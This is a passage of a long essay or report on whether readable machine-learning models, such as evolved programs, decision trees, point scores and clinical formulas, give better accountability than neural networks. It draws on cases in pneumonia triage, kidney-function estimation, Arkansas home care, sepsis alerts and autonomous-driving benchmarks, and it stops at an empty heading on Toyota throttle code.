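They also measured how long it takes to verify the small networks. For each task they generated 500 random questions about whether a network could ever choose certain actions in a given range of situations, and timed the cases where the answer was no. Verification time grew exponentially as the networks became larger and slower to compute. They did not time the trees. Their largest networks have only 32 hidden units, so the result is weak evidence about the much larger networks that the best current verifiers can handle.

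### A landing program against a network

Guo and colleagues also used LunarLander, and had GPT-4o write Python programs for it. They compared their best program, which took about 200 LLM calls, with a network of roughly 10,000 parameters. Both used about a million steps of simulated flight.

| | Evolved program | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 143.6 | 214 |
| Flights with a reward of at least 200 | 70% | 60% |

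A longer search did not make the code harder to read. As the number of LLM calls rose from 45 to 200, the program shrank from 80 lines to 59 and its average reward more than doubled.

Guo and colleagues conclude that the program is more reliable by safety-critical measures, but their evidence is weak. They scored each program on ten flights, so if the success rates come from tests of that size, they differ by a single landing. A reward of 200 is also a poor measure of safety, because it depends on fuel use and precision as well as on landing intact, and a crash deducts 100 points.

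The averages suggest that the program's failures were worse than the network's. The program's successful flights earned at least 200 each, so the other 30 per cent averaged at most 12. If successful flights averaged 240 for both policies, the failed ones averaged about −81 for the program and 175 for the network. In that case, many of the network's failures may have been clumsy landings, while many of the program's were probably crashes. Guo and colleagues do not report how often either policy crashed, but they say that evolved programs tend to succeed decisively or fail completely.

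The program is easier to fix after a crash, because an engineer can find and change the line that fired the wrong engine, though she would still need to test the new version. Verma and colleagues' racing program was slower around the track than the network it imitated, so in both cases the readable policy did worse on average.

### Images, sound and free text

Rudin agrees that networks dominate in computer vision and language, and she attributes this to the small part luck plays there. A photograph of a chair always shows a chair. As in the version of the lending example without luck, a model that leaves out a relevant distinction loses all the accuracy that distinction would have added.

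Individual inputs also mean little on their own. A greyscale image of 200 by 200 pixels has 40,000 brightness values, and nearly all of them may change if the patient moves slightly. Sound recordings have the same problem, with thousands of measurements per second. Words have meanings, but these depend on the rest of the sentence. A rule that looks for "pneumonia" in a doctor's notes will also flag a patient with "no sign of pneumonia".

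Rudin's argument for readable models has limits in medicine. *Tackling COVID-19 through Responsible AI Innovation* (2020) objects that some of the most important medical uses of machine learning involve complex data such as scans. Rudin and colleagues allow exceptions, including when a model is always right or when nobody has a practical way to build a readable one. The second exception matters more for medical images, because few models of them are always right.

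For images, Rudin suggests a network that compares parts of a picture with typical parts of training images. To identify a clay-coloured sparrow, for example, it matches the bird's head, throat and feathers with stored examples and adds up the similarities. She reports that such networks are about as accurate as the ones they were adapted from. A person can see which parts were matched and how much each match counted. But a neural network still calculates the similarities, and it may score two patches as similar for reasons no birdwatcher would accept.

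The other option is to have a network turn the image into named quantities, such as the width of the heart or the presence of fluid in the lungs, and to apply a readable program to those. The program then cannot use anything the designers did not name, including patterns that a radiologist recognises but cannot describe. The network's errors also carry over to the program. If a rule needs five findings and the network gets each right 95 per cent of the time, all five are right for only 77 per cent of patients, assuming the errors are independent. And if the network passes on only "yes" or "no", the program treats a 51 per cent chance of fluid in the lungs the same as a 99 per cent chance.

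Leaving information out can be useful. Rudin describes a network for detecting pneumonia that had learned to use the word "portable" on some X-rays, which indicates the type of machine rather than the state of the lungs. A readable program that receives only named medical findings cannot use that word directly. But the network that supplies the findings still can, and it might report fluid in the lungs more often when the word is present. The program would then repeat the error while appearing to rely on a sensible medical finding.

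Many systems use features that have no names. In one benchmark that Prior Labs use for tables with attached pictures, a network summarises each picture, and the software compresses the summary to 30 numbers for models that cannot read images. These numbers are convenient for prediction, but a decision tree that tests them is no easier to understand than one that tests pixels.

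## Accountability for learned models in medicine

If a readable model makes a few more mistakes than a network, it needs some other advantage to make up for them. One possible advantage is accountability, which means that a patient, a regulator or an investigator can find out why the model produced a result, contest it and have it corrected. Medicine has several well-documented cases that help show whether readable models provide this, some of them decades old. The models in these cases are short rules, sums and formulas, much simpler than most of the programs in earlier sections. If people miss faults even in these, they are unlikely to do better with evolved code.

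### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, a group of doctors and computer scientists, many of them in Pittsburgh, wanted a model that could pick out pneumonia patients who would be safe at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) reports on eight kinds of model, fitted to the records of 9,847 patients and tested on 4,352 others. They included a neural network, logistic regression and a set of learned rules, and the error rates of all eight were within one percentage point of each other.

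*The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes learned rules for identifying patients at low risk of death. A typical rule labels a patient low-risk if she is under 23 and her blood oxygen is above 47.5. To make the rules cautious, the team weighted one mistake, labelling a patient low-risk who then died, up to 80 times as heavily as the opposite mistake. At a ratio of 30, the rules labelled 1,521 of the test patients low-risk, of whom 15 had died. This met the doctors' target of a death rate of about 1 per cent.

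*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that one learned rule gave patients with asthma a lower risk of dying than other patients, the pattern that Lipton recalls. Hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than average. Suppose that 20 out of 100 such patients would die at home, but only 5 would die in intensive care. The records would include only the 5 deaths in intensive care. A model that uses those records to decide who can go home will then recommend sending asthma patients home, even though earlier patients survived because they were in hospital.

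More testing on the same records would not have exposed the flaw in the asthma rule, because the test patients with asthma had also received intensive care. A model with the rule scores better on those patients than a model without it. Cooper and colleagues knew that their data covered only hospital patients, so they explicitly assumed that someone with a very low risk of dying in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. That assumption fails for patients with asthma, but a reader needs medical knowledge to see this.

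The neural network was a strong candidate for the planned clinical trial because it was the most accurate model. The team reasoned that it must have learned the asthma pattern too. They could have fixed that, for example by removing asthma from the inputs and retraining, but they worried because they had no way to find out what else the network had learned. For example, it might have rated pregnant women as low-risk because doctors treat them aggressively. The team decided to go ahead only with models they could read, such as logistic regression, in which they could change the weight on asthma from negative to zero or positive.

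The famous story of the asthma rule rests mainly on an account that Caruana, who had worked on the project, wrote two decades later. Ambrosino and colleagues print two sample rules, neither about asthma. Caruana and colleagues do not say who noticed the asthma rule.

They may overstate how much accuracy the team gave up. They report that on one of the project's datasets the network had an AUC of 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) gives the full results. The network scored 0.863 and a rule learner 0.851, a difference that could easily be chance with 686 test patients. Logistic regression was among the worst of the 11 models. So a readable model could be nearly as accurate as the network on these data, though choosing logistic regression could have reduced accuracy considerably.

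### Editing the model

Caruana and colleagues fitted a newer kind of readable model to the 1990s data. It adds up 56 terms, made up of one curve for each input and a few two-input charts. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.849 for the better of two methods that combine many trees. The asthma pattern appeared again, as a term that anyone can look at and change.

Each term adds to or subtracts from a total score, which the model converts to a probability:

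probability of death = 1 / (1 + exp(−total score))

A patient with asthma might have an asthma term of −0.4 and other terms that add up to −4.4. The total is −4.8, which gives a predicted risk of 0.8 per cent. If the hospital sends home everyone below 1 per cent, he goes home. If a doctor sets the asthma term to zero, his predicted risk rises to 1.2 per cent, and if she changes it to +0.4, it rises to 1.8 per cent, so he stays in hospital in both cases.

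The doctor has to supply the new number herself. She cannot learn from the records how dangerous asthma is without intensive care, because hardly any of the patients with asthma went without it. Setting the term to zero would still be wrong, because it treats asthma as harmless. Retraining the model without asthma could be worse, since related inputs such as wheezing might take over part of the effect. Caruana and colleagues warn that the remaining curves change when somebody removes an input and retrains.

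The other curves had more problems. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, probably for the same reason as asthma. The curve for heart rate had an odd shape because the database recorded every normal or missing value as zero, which left no readings between 40 and 120. Nobody on the original project had recognised the problems with lung disease and chest pain, even though the team had readable models and was looking for such faults. Slides by Caruana (2022) add a history of heart disease to the list. Experts who read a short model can evidently still miss faults in it.

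The slides also describe the unedited model as correct for a health insurer. An insurer needs to predict how many patients with asthma will die given the care they normally receive, and these patients die less often than average. Whether the asthma term is a fault therefore depends on the model's purpose, which nobody can determine by inspecting the model.

### A score that doctors add up by hand

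The model that reached the bedside was simpler still. Fine, Auble and colleagues (1997), in *A Prediction Rule to Identify Low-Risk Patients with Community-Acquired Pneumonia*, derived a score from 14,199 hospital patients, the same number as in the study by Cooper and colleagues. The Pneumonia Severity Index, as doctors now call it, sorts patients into five classes. For an invented patient, a woman of 72 with heart failure, the sum looks like this:

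| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| Age 72 | 72 |
| Female | −10 |
| Heart failure | 10 |
| 32 breaths per minute (30 or more counts) | 20 |
| Blood sodium of 128 (below 130 counts) | 20 |
| Total | 112 |

A total from 91 to 130 puts her in the fourth class, in which 8 or 9 per cent of patients die, so she should be in hospital. Her doctor can see that the fast breathing and the low sodium account for 40 of the points. If the laboratory has mixed up her sodium result, he can subtract 20 points and find that she is still in the same class.

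The score does not include asthma, so a 30-year-old with severe asthma goes into the lowest class if they have normal vital signs and none of the five illnesses it lists. A doctor reading the score can easily see a harmful rule about asthma, but has to remember asthma unprompted to notice that a rule is missing.

Unlike most readable models, this score has been studied in use. Studies with 6,773 patients at 36 sites in five countries found that it improved care overall. Doctors therefore have reason to rely on it both because they can follow its arithmetic and because others have checked what happens to patients when hospitals use it.

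RiskSLIM, a method by Berk Ustun and Cynthia Rudin, improves on earlier ways of finding such scores by searching directly for the best small whole-number points instead of rounding the weights of a larger model. Aaron Struck and colleagues used it in 2017 to build 2HELPS2B, which predicts seizures in hospital patients from six items, five of them patterns in a recording of brain activity. In 2023, William La Cava and colleagues reported using symbolic regression on health records to produce a formula with six inputs for finding patients whose high blood pressure resists treatment. The formula found 62 per cent of these patients, and 70 per cent of those it flagged had the condition. Doctors in both groups helped decide which inputs made sense, as the Pittsburgh team had done.

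### The race term in kidney formulas

Doctors judge kidneys by how much blood they filter per minute. Measuring this directly is slow and expensive, so laboratories estimate it from creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. The estimate comes from a formula that researchers fit to patients whose filtration they have measured, which makes it a learned formula, although people chose its form. *Role of Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate in Clinical Research* gives the version from 2021. For men it is:

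```
estimate = 142 * min(c/0.9, 1)^(-0.302) * max(c/0.9, 1)^(-1.2) * 0.9938^age
```

Here c is creatinine in milligrams per decilitre. For a man of 50 with a creatinine of 3.6, c/0.9 is 4, so the first power is 1 and the second is 0.189. The age factor is 0.733, and the estimate is 19.7.

The previous version, from 2009, had slightly different numbers and also multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was Black. It gave this man 18.6 if he was not Black and 21.5 if he was. Patients start to earn priority for a transplant only when their estimate is below 20, according to CU Anschutz, the University of Colorado's medical campus. With the extra factor, a Black patient reached that threshold only when the estimate for anyone else with the same blood test had fallen to 17.3. If his kidneys were losing two units a year, he would start earning priority about 16 months later.

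*Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation* (Mohottige, Olabisi and Boulware, 2023) traces the factor to a 1999 formula, which set it at 1.21. The formula's developers had found that Black participants filtered more blood, on average, than white participants with the same creatinine. But study staff had assigned people to these groups by skin colour, and the suggested explanation, greater muscle mass, relied on studies with serious flaws. The 1999 data included only 197 Black people, according to AAMCNews' *Confronting race in diagnosis*.

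The best-known challenge came in 2015, when Cameron Nutt, a first-year student at Harvard Medical School, asked his teacher, Melanie Hoenig, why the formula made Black patients' kidneys look healthier when Black people have the highest risk of kidney failure. Hoenig had no good answer. Her hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess, dropped the race factor in 2017, and the University of Washington did so in June 2020 after similar student campaigns. A first-year student could raise the question because the formula was public and race was one of its named inputs. If a neural network had made the same error when estimating kidney function from a scan, it would have had no race term for him to question.

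But the factor had been in print since 1999. Some experts had objected for years, and thousands of doctors had used the formula without changing it. The profession acted only after outsiders got involved and a national argument about racism took place in 2020.

Being able to read the formula also did not settle how to correct it. Andrew Levey, who had led its development, and his colleagues warned that without the race factor, the formula would underestimate Black patients' kidney function. Doctors might then take patients off useful drugs, such as metformin for diabetes. *Prevalence of Chronic Kidney Disease Among Black Individuals in the US* calculates that removing the factor would lead to about 981,000 more Black adults being diagnosed with chronic kidney disease.

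In *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race*, Inker, Eneanya and colleagues (2021) compared the formulas on 4,050 people whose kidney filtration had been measured. The table shows each formula's typical error, in millilitres per minute for a body of standard size.

| Formula | Black patients | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, with the race factor | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
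| 2009, factor deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| 2021, fitted again without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

By these figures the old formula was the most accurate. The gap between the two groups' errors was 3.2 with the race factor and about 7.6 with either replacement. A joint task force of two kidney organisations nevertheless recommended in 2021 that every US laboratory adopt the new formula at once. *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients* describes how, besides accuracy, the task force weighed the consequences for care and whether the formula suited individual patients. Overestimating kidney function delays a transplant, and underestimating it may lead to unnecessary treatment, so the two errors are not equally bad. People could argue about this openly because they could read the formula, but the argument was about values as much as numbers.

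Adding a second blood marker, cystatin C, helped more than either edit. When Inker and colleagues added it and left out race, the error for Black patients was smaller than with creatinine alone, the error for other patients was similar, and the gap between the two groups narrowed. A later European study, *Impact of Adopting the Race/Ethnicity-Free 2021 CKD-EPI Equation on Cardiovascular Risk Stratification*, found that the 2021 formula with creatinine alone did not make diagnosis more accurate.

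The kidney case is unusual because patients regained waiting time they had lost. According to HRSA's *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race-inclusive eGFR calculations*, a policy in force since January 2023 requires US hospitals to review their waiting lists and backdate the waiting times of Black patients whom the old formula had delayed. A simple formula makes this easy, since anyone can enter an old blood test result and find when the patient would have qualified. HealthDay (2026) reports 21,119 such corrections. The median gain was 1.7 years, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and the transplant rate for Black patients rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings before it levelled off. The rise was measured by comparing the periods before and after the policy, so other changes may have contributed.

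Some patients have sued, including a Black veteran who accuses the United Network for Organ Sharing of inflating his kidney scores. In February 2026, a federal judge in Georgia let his suit continue, according to Law360's *Holt v. United Network for Organ Sharing et al*.

### Home care in Arkansas

People in Arkansas had a harder time finding out how a formula had affected them. The state pays for helpers who wash, dress and feed disabled people at home. Nurses used to decide how many hours each person needed. According to the Arkansas Department of Human Services, in January 2016 it began using a system called Resource Utilization Groups, which sorts people into groups based on their assessment answers and gives each group a number of hours. About 8,800 people were in the programme.

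Many of them suddenly got less help. Those who sued said the change had cut their hours by 43 per cent on average, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017). Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours a week to 32. A visiting nurse could tell her the result but had no power to change it.

This model was very readable in form, since someone with the assessment and the sorting rules could have worked out any person's hours by hand. But the people affected did not have the rules, and officials struggled to explain individual results. A 2018 report in The Verge, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, describes two errors found during the litigation. The contractor had installed a version that left out problems related to diabetes, and the program handled cerebral palsy wrongly, which gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours,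 mostly too few. A reader can find faults like these by comparing the code with the published method, but nobody with a reason to look had done so until people sued.

In May 2018, Judge Wendell Griffen barred the department from using the formula until it had adopted the rule correctly. He found that the department had failed to give the public proper notice before adopting it, not that the formula was bad (Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, 2018, *DHS to appeal ban on formula*). The newspaper reports that within a week the department got an emergency rule approved and kept using the formula, and that the judge then ordered it to stop a second time. The state could not go back to relying on nurses' judgment either, because a federal official refused, in an email the newspaper quotes, to let it use "a subjective methodology such as professional discretion".

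The reason for that refusal is that two nurses may give the same person different hours, while a fixed rule at least gives the same hours for the same answers. The disagreement is over what else the people affected by a rule are entitled to. IHPI's *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* quotes Richard Eppink, a lawyer who fought a similar system in Idaho: "You have to be able to understand what a machine did." Brant Fries, a professor at the University of Michigan who designed the Arkansas system, finds this argument strange. He recommends protecting people from sudden cuts when a state switches to one of his systems.

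Fries reasonably argues that most people care more about a fair result than an explanation. But the errors in Arkansas were in how the state had installed his method, so even a good method did not protect people. Dobbs needed a sheet showing her answers, the group they put her in and the rule that connected the two. She could then have seen whether her cerebral palsy had counted, and the state could have produced such a sheet for every person at little cost.

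### A simple model that outsiders could not read

Epic, the largest US supplier of hospital record systems, sells a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The original version used a form of logistic regression, the kind of model the Pittsburgh team chose because doctors could read it, but Epic did not publish the weights. Hundreds of hospitals used the model while outside researchers had hardly any evidence of how well it worked.

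In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan compared the scores from Epic's sepsis model with outcomes in 38,455 hospital stays. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 in its documents. Wong and colleagues found an AUC of 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. At the threshold their hospital used, the model raised an alarm in 18 per cent of stays and still missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis. Only 12 per cent of the alarms were for patients who had it.

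To discover this, they needed the model's scores, the patients' records and permission to publish, but they did not need to read the model. An outside test is a better way to find out whether a model works than reading it, and examining the weights would not have produced the figure of 0.63.

Reading the model would have helped explain its problems. The news site STAT reported in 2022 that Epic had revised the model to rely less on doctors' orders for antibiotics. A doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects an infection already, so a model that relies on the order will look accurate in old records but add little to what the doctor already knows. As in the asthma problem, the model had picked up doctors' behaviour along with the illness. Any clinician who saw "antibiotics ordered" in a list of inputs could have raised this problem before any hospital started using the model.

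### What the law asks for

US law gives developers a reason to make their models reviewable. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that supports a doctor's decisions is exempt from regulation as a medical device if it meets several conditions. One is that the doctor can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not have to rely mainly on the software. Software that analyses medical images cannot qualify, even if a doctor can review the basis for its output. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026, looks for a plain-language account of how the software works, the data it is based on and the results of testing.

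The Pneumonia Severity Index would easily meet the exemption's condition that a doctor be able to review the software. The original Epic model came without its weights or a full account of its testing, so a doctor had much less to review. But the condition doesn't require her to actually do the review. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people who could see inside a model were worse at correcting its large mistakes, and a doctor with twenty patients waiting has little time to review anything. An exemption that depends on her review should at least require testing the software with doctors, including on some cases it gets wrong.

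The European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to give the organisations that use them enough information to interpret the output. It also gives people a right to an explanation of the role certain systems played in decisions that seriously affect them. The systems it covers include those that public authorities use to decide who gets benefits and health services, so a European version of the Arkansas formula could fall under the Act if it counted as AI. A simple scoring rule written entirely by hand may not count as AI.

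The EU's duties for high-risk AI systems don't help patients yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", National Law Review, July 2026).

### Trials and staged review

Some medical systems are too complex for anyone to read but may be too accurate to reject. "Building Medical Superintelligence" (Microsoft AI, October 2026) reports that MAI-DxO, a system that works through a case by asking questions and ordering tests, was right on 83 per cent of very hard simulated cases, against 36 per cent for general physicians with reference materials. On more ordinary emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 per cent. Rudin's argument for readable models depends on their being about as accurate as complex ones, and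 no short program comes near MAI-DxO's accuracy.

With a gap that large, requiring readable models would mean many more wrong diagnoses. The alternative is to hold a system accountable for its results, as Wong and colleagues did with Epic's system. Simulated cases can test whether diagnoses are right, but not whether patients do better. To measure that, Cooper and colleagues proposed in 1997 giving a model to randomly chosen doctors and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other doctors' patients.

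A trial like this can catch faults that old records hide. If a model sends people with asthma home, some of them will die, and the trial will record those deaths, but there may be too few for anyone to notice the fault. Suppose each group has 1,000 low-risk patients, 50 of whom have asthma, and going home raises the risk of death for those 50 from 2 to 10 per cent. The model then causes four extra deaths. If the comparison group has 10 deaths in total, the trial shows 14 against 10, which could easily be chance. A doctor who reads the asthma rule can spot the fault without waiting for deaths. Trials measure the average effect well but are weak on small groups, which is where reading the model helped most in the pneumonia case. If nobody can read a system, researchers can partly make up for this by deciding beforehand which groups to examine and recruiting more patients from them, but they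 have to think of those groups first.

In a Utah pilot, an AI from Nolla Health has issued new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit since October 2026 ("Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions", Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026). A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions for the next 400 after they are made, and then checks a weekly sample.

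Reviews of this size are enough to catch common mistakes. If one prescription in 20 is wrong, the first 100 will almost certainly include some mistakes. If one in 200 is wrong, there is a 61 per cent chance that the first 100 include none, and an 8 per cent chance that the first 500 do. Reviews of this size are reasonable for acne, because the AI can choose only from a short list of skin treatments and most mistakes will do little harm. For deciding which pneumonia patients to send home, one serious mistake in 200 would be far too many, and a review of 500 patients could miss the problem.

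## Accountability for learned models in driving

A physician can approve each prescription a model suggests, but a car acts several times a second, so people usually ask why it did something only after something has gone wrong. Paleja, Niu and colleagues (2022) argue in *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving* that a readable model would show insurers, police, developers and passengers how a car makes its decisions. Researchers have tested such models mostly in simulators. The best-known driverless cars on public roads run software that outsiders cannot read, and regulators judge it mainly by how the cars behave.

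### A slow program and a fast network

In the TORCS racing simulator, Verma and colleagues' learned program was slower than the neural network it imitated but did better on their other tests. A lower standard deviation in the steering commands means smoother driving.

| Test | Program | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Lap time, easier track | 61.6 seconds | 54.3 seconds |
| Lap time, Aalborg | 158.9 seconds | 109.7 seconds |
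| Steering spread, easier track | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| Steering spread, Aalborg | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| Distance before crashing with faulty sensors, easier track | 1,976 m | 21 m |
| Distance before crashing with faulty sensors, Aalborg | 1,477 m | 71 m |
| Unseen tracks completed | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

In the sensor test, the readings for engine speed and track position went missing with a probability of 50 per cent. Verma and colleagues chose these two sensors because the program depends on them, which makes its result more impressive. On the unseen tracks, the network crashed after 1.6 to 3.2 kilometres.

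If writing a policy as a program makes a car safer on unfamiliar roads, regulators would have a reason to require programs even if nobody read them. Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, suspected a simpler explanation, which was that the program finished the unseen tracks because it drove slowly. To test this, they trained new networks with a more cautious version of the reward:

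reward = β × forward speed − sideways speed − car's speed × distance from the centre line

For a car pointing straight ahead, the reward is its speed times (β − distance), where distance is 0 on the centre line and 1 at the edge of the track. With the original reward (β = 1), driving faster increases the reward anywhere on the track, but with the cautious one (β = 0.5), it does so only in the middle half.

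On the easier track, 13 of 30 cautious networks learned to complete a lap. Ten of the 13 also finished one unseen track, and nine finished the other. On Aalborg, only 4 of 15 networks learned to complete a lap, but all four finished both unseen tracks. Those four lapped Aalborg in 2 minutes 24 seconds on average, about 14 seconds faster than the program.

So a network can also cope with new tracks, and much of the program's apparent advantage came from how the original network was trained. The program may still be more dependable, since some networks that had mastered the easier track crashed on an unseen one, while all three programs from Verma and colleagues' method finished. But three programs are too few to settle this, because even if one in four such programs crashed on new tracks, all three would finish 42 per cent of the time. Rajabpour and colleagues expect that faster programs would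 also crash, but they did not test this or repeat the sensor test.

A reader could not have found this explanation in the accelerator program's code. The program has a target engine speed of 0.44 or 0.40, but nothing in it shows that these speeds are low for the track.

Rajabpour and colleagues found better evidence for programs in a parking task, in which a car must leave a space between two parked cars. The learned programs are state machines, which switch between a few fixed actions when certain conditions hold. For example, the car might drive forward and to the left until it is within 0.30 of the car in front, then reverse to the right. The researchers trained programs and networks on spaces 12 to 13.5 units long and tested them on shorter spaces of 11 to 12 units.

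The networks solved 86 per cent of the training cases but only 18 per cent of the tighter ones, while the programs solved 26 and 16 per cent. Neither is good enough for a real car. Two of the 30 programs solved all 100 training cases, and both also solved all 100 tighter ones. Six of the 15 networks solved every training case, but no network solved every tighter one. A developer could therefore have used training results to pick a program that solved all the tighter cases, but not to pick a network that did. This is useful to anyone who must approve a model before seeing it in new conditions, but the evidence comes from only two programs.

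### Trees on a simulated highway

Paleja and colleagues report that their ICCTs, decision trees that end in small formulas, outperform networks by up to 33 per cent in driving. This figure comes from a task in which one car has to smooth the flow of traffic on a circular road with several lanes. It matches the best tree's margin over the average of three networks, one of which had only 221 parameters and did badly. The best tree scored only 3 per cent higher than the best network (1,281 against 1,240), but it had far fewer parameters (269 against 3,266).

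The model of the I-94 highway is a better test because Paleja and colleagues also counted dangerous behaviour there. The car enters the highway by one ramp and leaves by another. Its reward rises with speed and falls with delays, small gaps, a missed exit, emergency braking and unsafe lane changes. An unsafe lane change is an attempt to move into too small a gap or a lane that does not exist. The table gives the average return over ten test drives and the total number of unsafe lane changes.

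| Model | Parameters | Average return | Unsafe lane changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree, 2 branches, 1 input per formula | 15 | 879 | 14 |
| Tree, 2 branches, 2 inputs | 23 | 900 | 7 |
| Tree, 4 branches, 1 input | 33 | 859 | 30 |
| Tree, 4 branches, 2 inputs | 49 | 911 | 0 |
| Tree, 8 branches, 1 input | 69 | 872 | 9 |
| Small network | 46 | 907 | 13 |
| Medium network | 862 | 901 | 0 |
| Large network | 71,426 | 897 | 3 |

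The simulator prevents collisions by braking hard, so Paleja and colleagues counted any deceleration above 10 metres per second squared as a collision. By this measure, only the large network had a collision.

Paleja and colleagues emphasise the tree with 49 parameters, which had the highest return and made no unsafe lane changes. The other four trees made between 7 and 30 unsafe lane changes. Size does not predict which trees are safe, since the one with 33 parameters was more dangerous than the one with 15. Return does not reliably predict safety either, because the small network had the second-highest return but made 13 unsafe lane changes.

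All five trees are about equally easy to read, but a reader would have had trouble picking out the safe one without running it. Whether a lane change is safe depends on where the other cars are at that moment, and the tree contains only thresholds and weights. Ten drives are also too few to establish that a tree is safe. A tree that made an unsafe lane change in a quarter of its drives would still complete ten drives without one about 6 per cent of the time.

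On a model of the I-280 highway in California, two of the trees achieved significantly higher returns than the networks. This road is harder to drive than I-94, with lanes that split, appear and end, but the comparison uses only returns, which were a poor measure of safety on I-94.

In another demonstration, an ICCT controlled one of 14 small robots driving in a figure of eight while a screen highlighted the branch of the tree in use. A crash investigator would want a similar record of the last few seconds before a collision.

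### Driving rules written by a language model

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ADRD*, had an LLM write the driving rules. Their system, which uses OpenAI's o3-mini, works in a loop:

1. A planner receives a description of the road, the traffic rules and a driving style, such as conservative or aggressive. It writes tactics in English, each with a condition for using it and a priority.
2. A coder turns the tactics into a Python function that chooses one of five actions every second: speed up, slow down, move left, move right or carry on.
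3. The function drives in a highway simulator.
4. After a collision, a summariser examines the last few seconds, the tactics and the code. It determines whether the tactic or the code was at fault and suggests a correction.

Under one tactic, a car that is closing quickly on the vehicle ahead should check the left lane for space, then the right, change lanes if that is safe, and otherwise slow down.

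Zeng and colleagues compared the finished rules with a trained network and with DiLu, a system that asks an LLM at every step what to do. The table shows the average time each drove safely in 20 random scenarios.

| Traffic | Written rules | DiLu | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, four lanes | 25.2 seconds | 23.0 seconds | 10.9 seconds |
| Hard, five lanes | 16.8 seconds | 16.0 seconds | 8.6 seconds |
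| Extreme, six lanes | 13.6 seconds | 10.1 seconds | 5.5 seconds |

The rules take less than a millionth of a second to choose an action, because an LLM wrote them in advance and they run without it. DiLu takes 12 to 14 seconds, which is far too slow for a real car.

These driving times are short because each drive ends at a collision or a time limit. The limit must be at least 25 seconds, since that was the average in normal traffic. If the limit was the same in all three settings, at least half of the drives in extreme traffic ended in a crash. The simulator contributes to these crashes because the car cannot go slower than 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per hour), so it cannot stop. The network is also a weak baseline, because Zeng and colleagues trained it in one way for 90,000 steps, and the racing experiments show how much a change in training can affect results.

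The rules also became harder to read as traffic got heavier. For an aggressive driving style, the decision tree grew from 49 nodes to 65 as the simulator's traffic density rose from 0.75 to 1.25. Its depth rose from 10 to 34, so a reader may have to follow 34 tests to explain one action. The main experiments used higher densities, from 2 to 3.

The English tactics may be more useful for accountability than the code, because they describe what the code is meant to do. The errors in the Arkansas home-care system went unnoticed partly because nobody had compared the installed program with the published method. An investigator with both the tactic and the code can check whether a car changed lanes because the tactic called for it or because the code had a bug. This check works only if the tactic is precise, and the phrase "significantly less than the safe distance" in the lane-changing tactic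 fits many thresholds.

### Where the positions come from

All these programs receive information that a real car has to compute from sensor data. The I-94 trees take 19 numbers as input, including the distance and speed of up to eight surrounding vehicles. Zeng and colleagues assume the program already has a simplified description of the road, and Verma and colleagues leave camera images to future work.

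Engineers often divide a driverless car's software into stages. Perception turns data from cameras, radar and lasers into a list of objects with positions and speeds. Prediction estimates where those objects will go, planning chooses what the car should do, and control sets the steering, accelerator and brakes. Perception relies on neural networks, for the same reason that readable models of medical images are rare. Planning and control work with named quantities, so a readable program could do those jobs. A car that uses one network for everything, from camera image to steering, produces no list of objects for such a program to use.

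Suppose a car changes lanes and hits a motorcyclist. Its planning rule allows a lane change if the nearest vehicle behind in the new lane is more than 15 metres away. The perception network's logged estimate of the distance to the motorcycle was 40 metres, but video shows it was 12. An investigator can see that the rule worked as written and perception failed. If the logged estimate had also been 12 metres, the fault would have been in the planning code or a later stage.

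The investigator could rerun a planning network with 12 in place of 40 and learn the same thing about this crash. The readable rule also shows the 15-metre threshold, which applies to every car with the same software. Before anyone is hurt, a safety engineer could object that 15 metres is too short on a fast road.

The log must also be precise enough for an investigator to recalculate the program's commands. The Aalborg accelerator program multiplies the latest change in engine speed by 48.79. If a log rounded engine speed to two decimal places, the calculated command could be wrong by about 0.5, when the command itself is often only 0.16. Even with the complete program, the investigator would not know whether the car had been speeding up.

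In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Investigators had a detailed log, and the US National Transportation Safety Board published its findings in 2019. The software first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, then classified her at various times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. At 1.2 seconds before the impact, the software recognised that a collision was imminent, but a rule intended to prevent reactions to false alarms delayed braking for one second. The board gave the probable cause as the human operator's failure to watch the road; she had been looking at her phone.

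An engineer can explain the rules about earlier positions and delayed braking in a sentence each, and can judge and change them. The changing classification is harder to account for, because the log shows when it changed but not what in the sensor data led to each label.

### The Toyota throttle code

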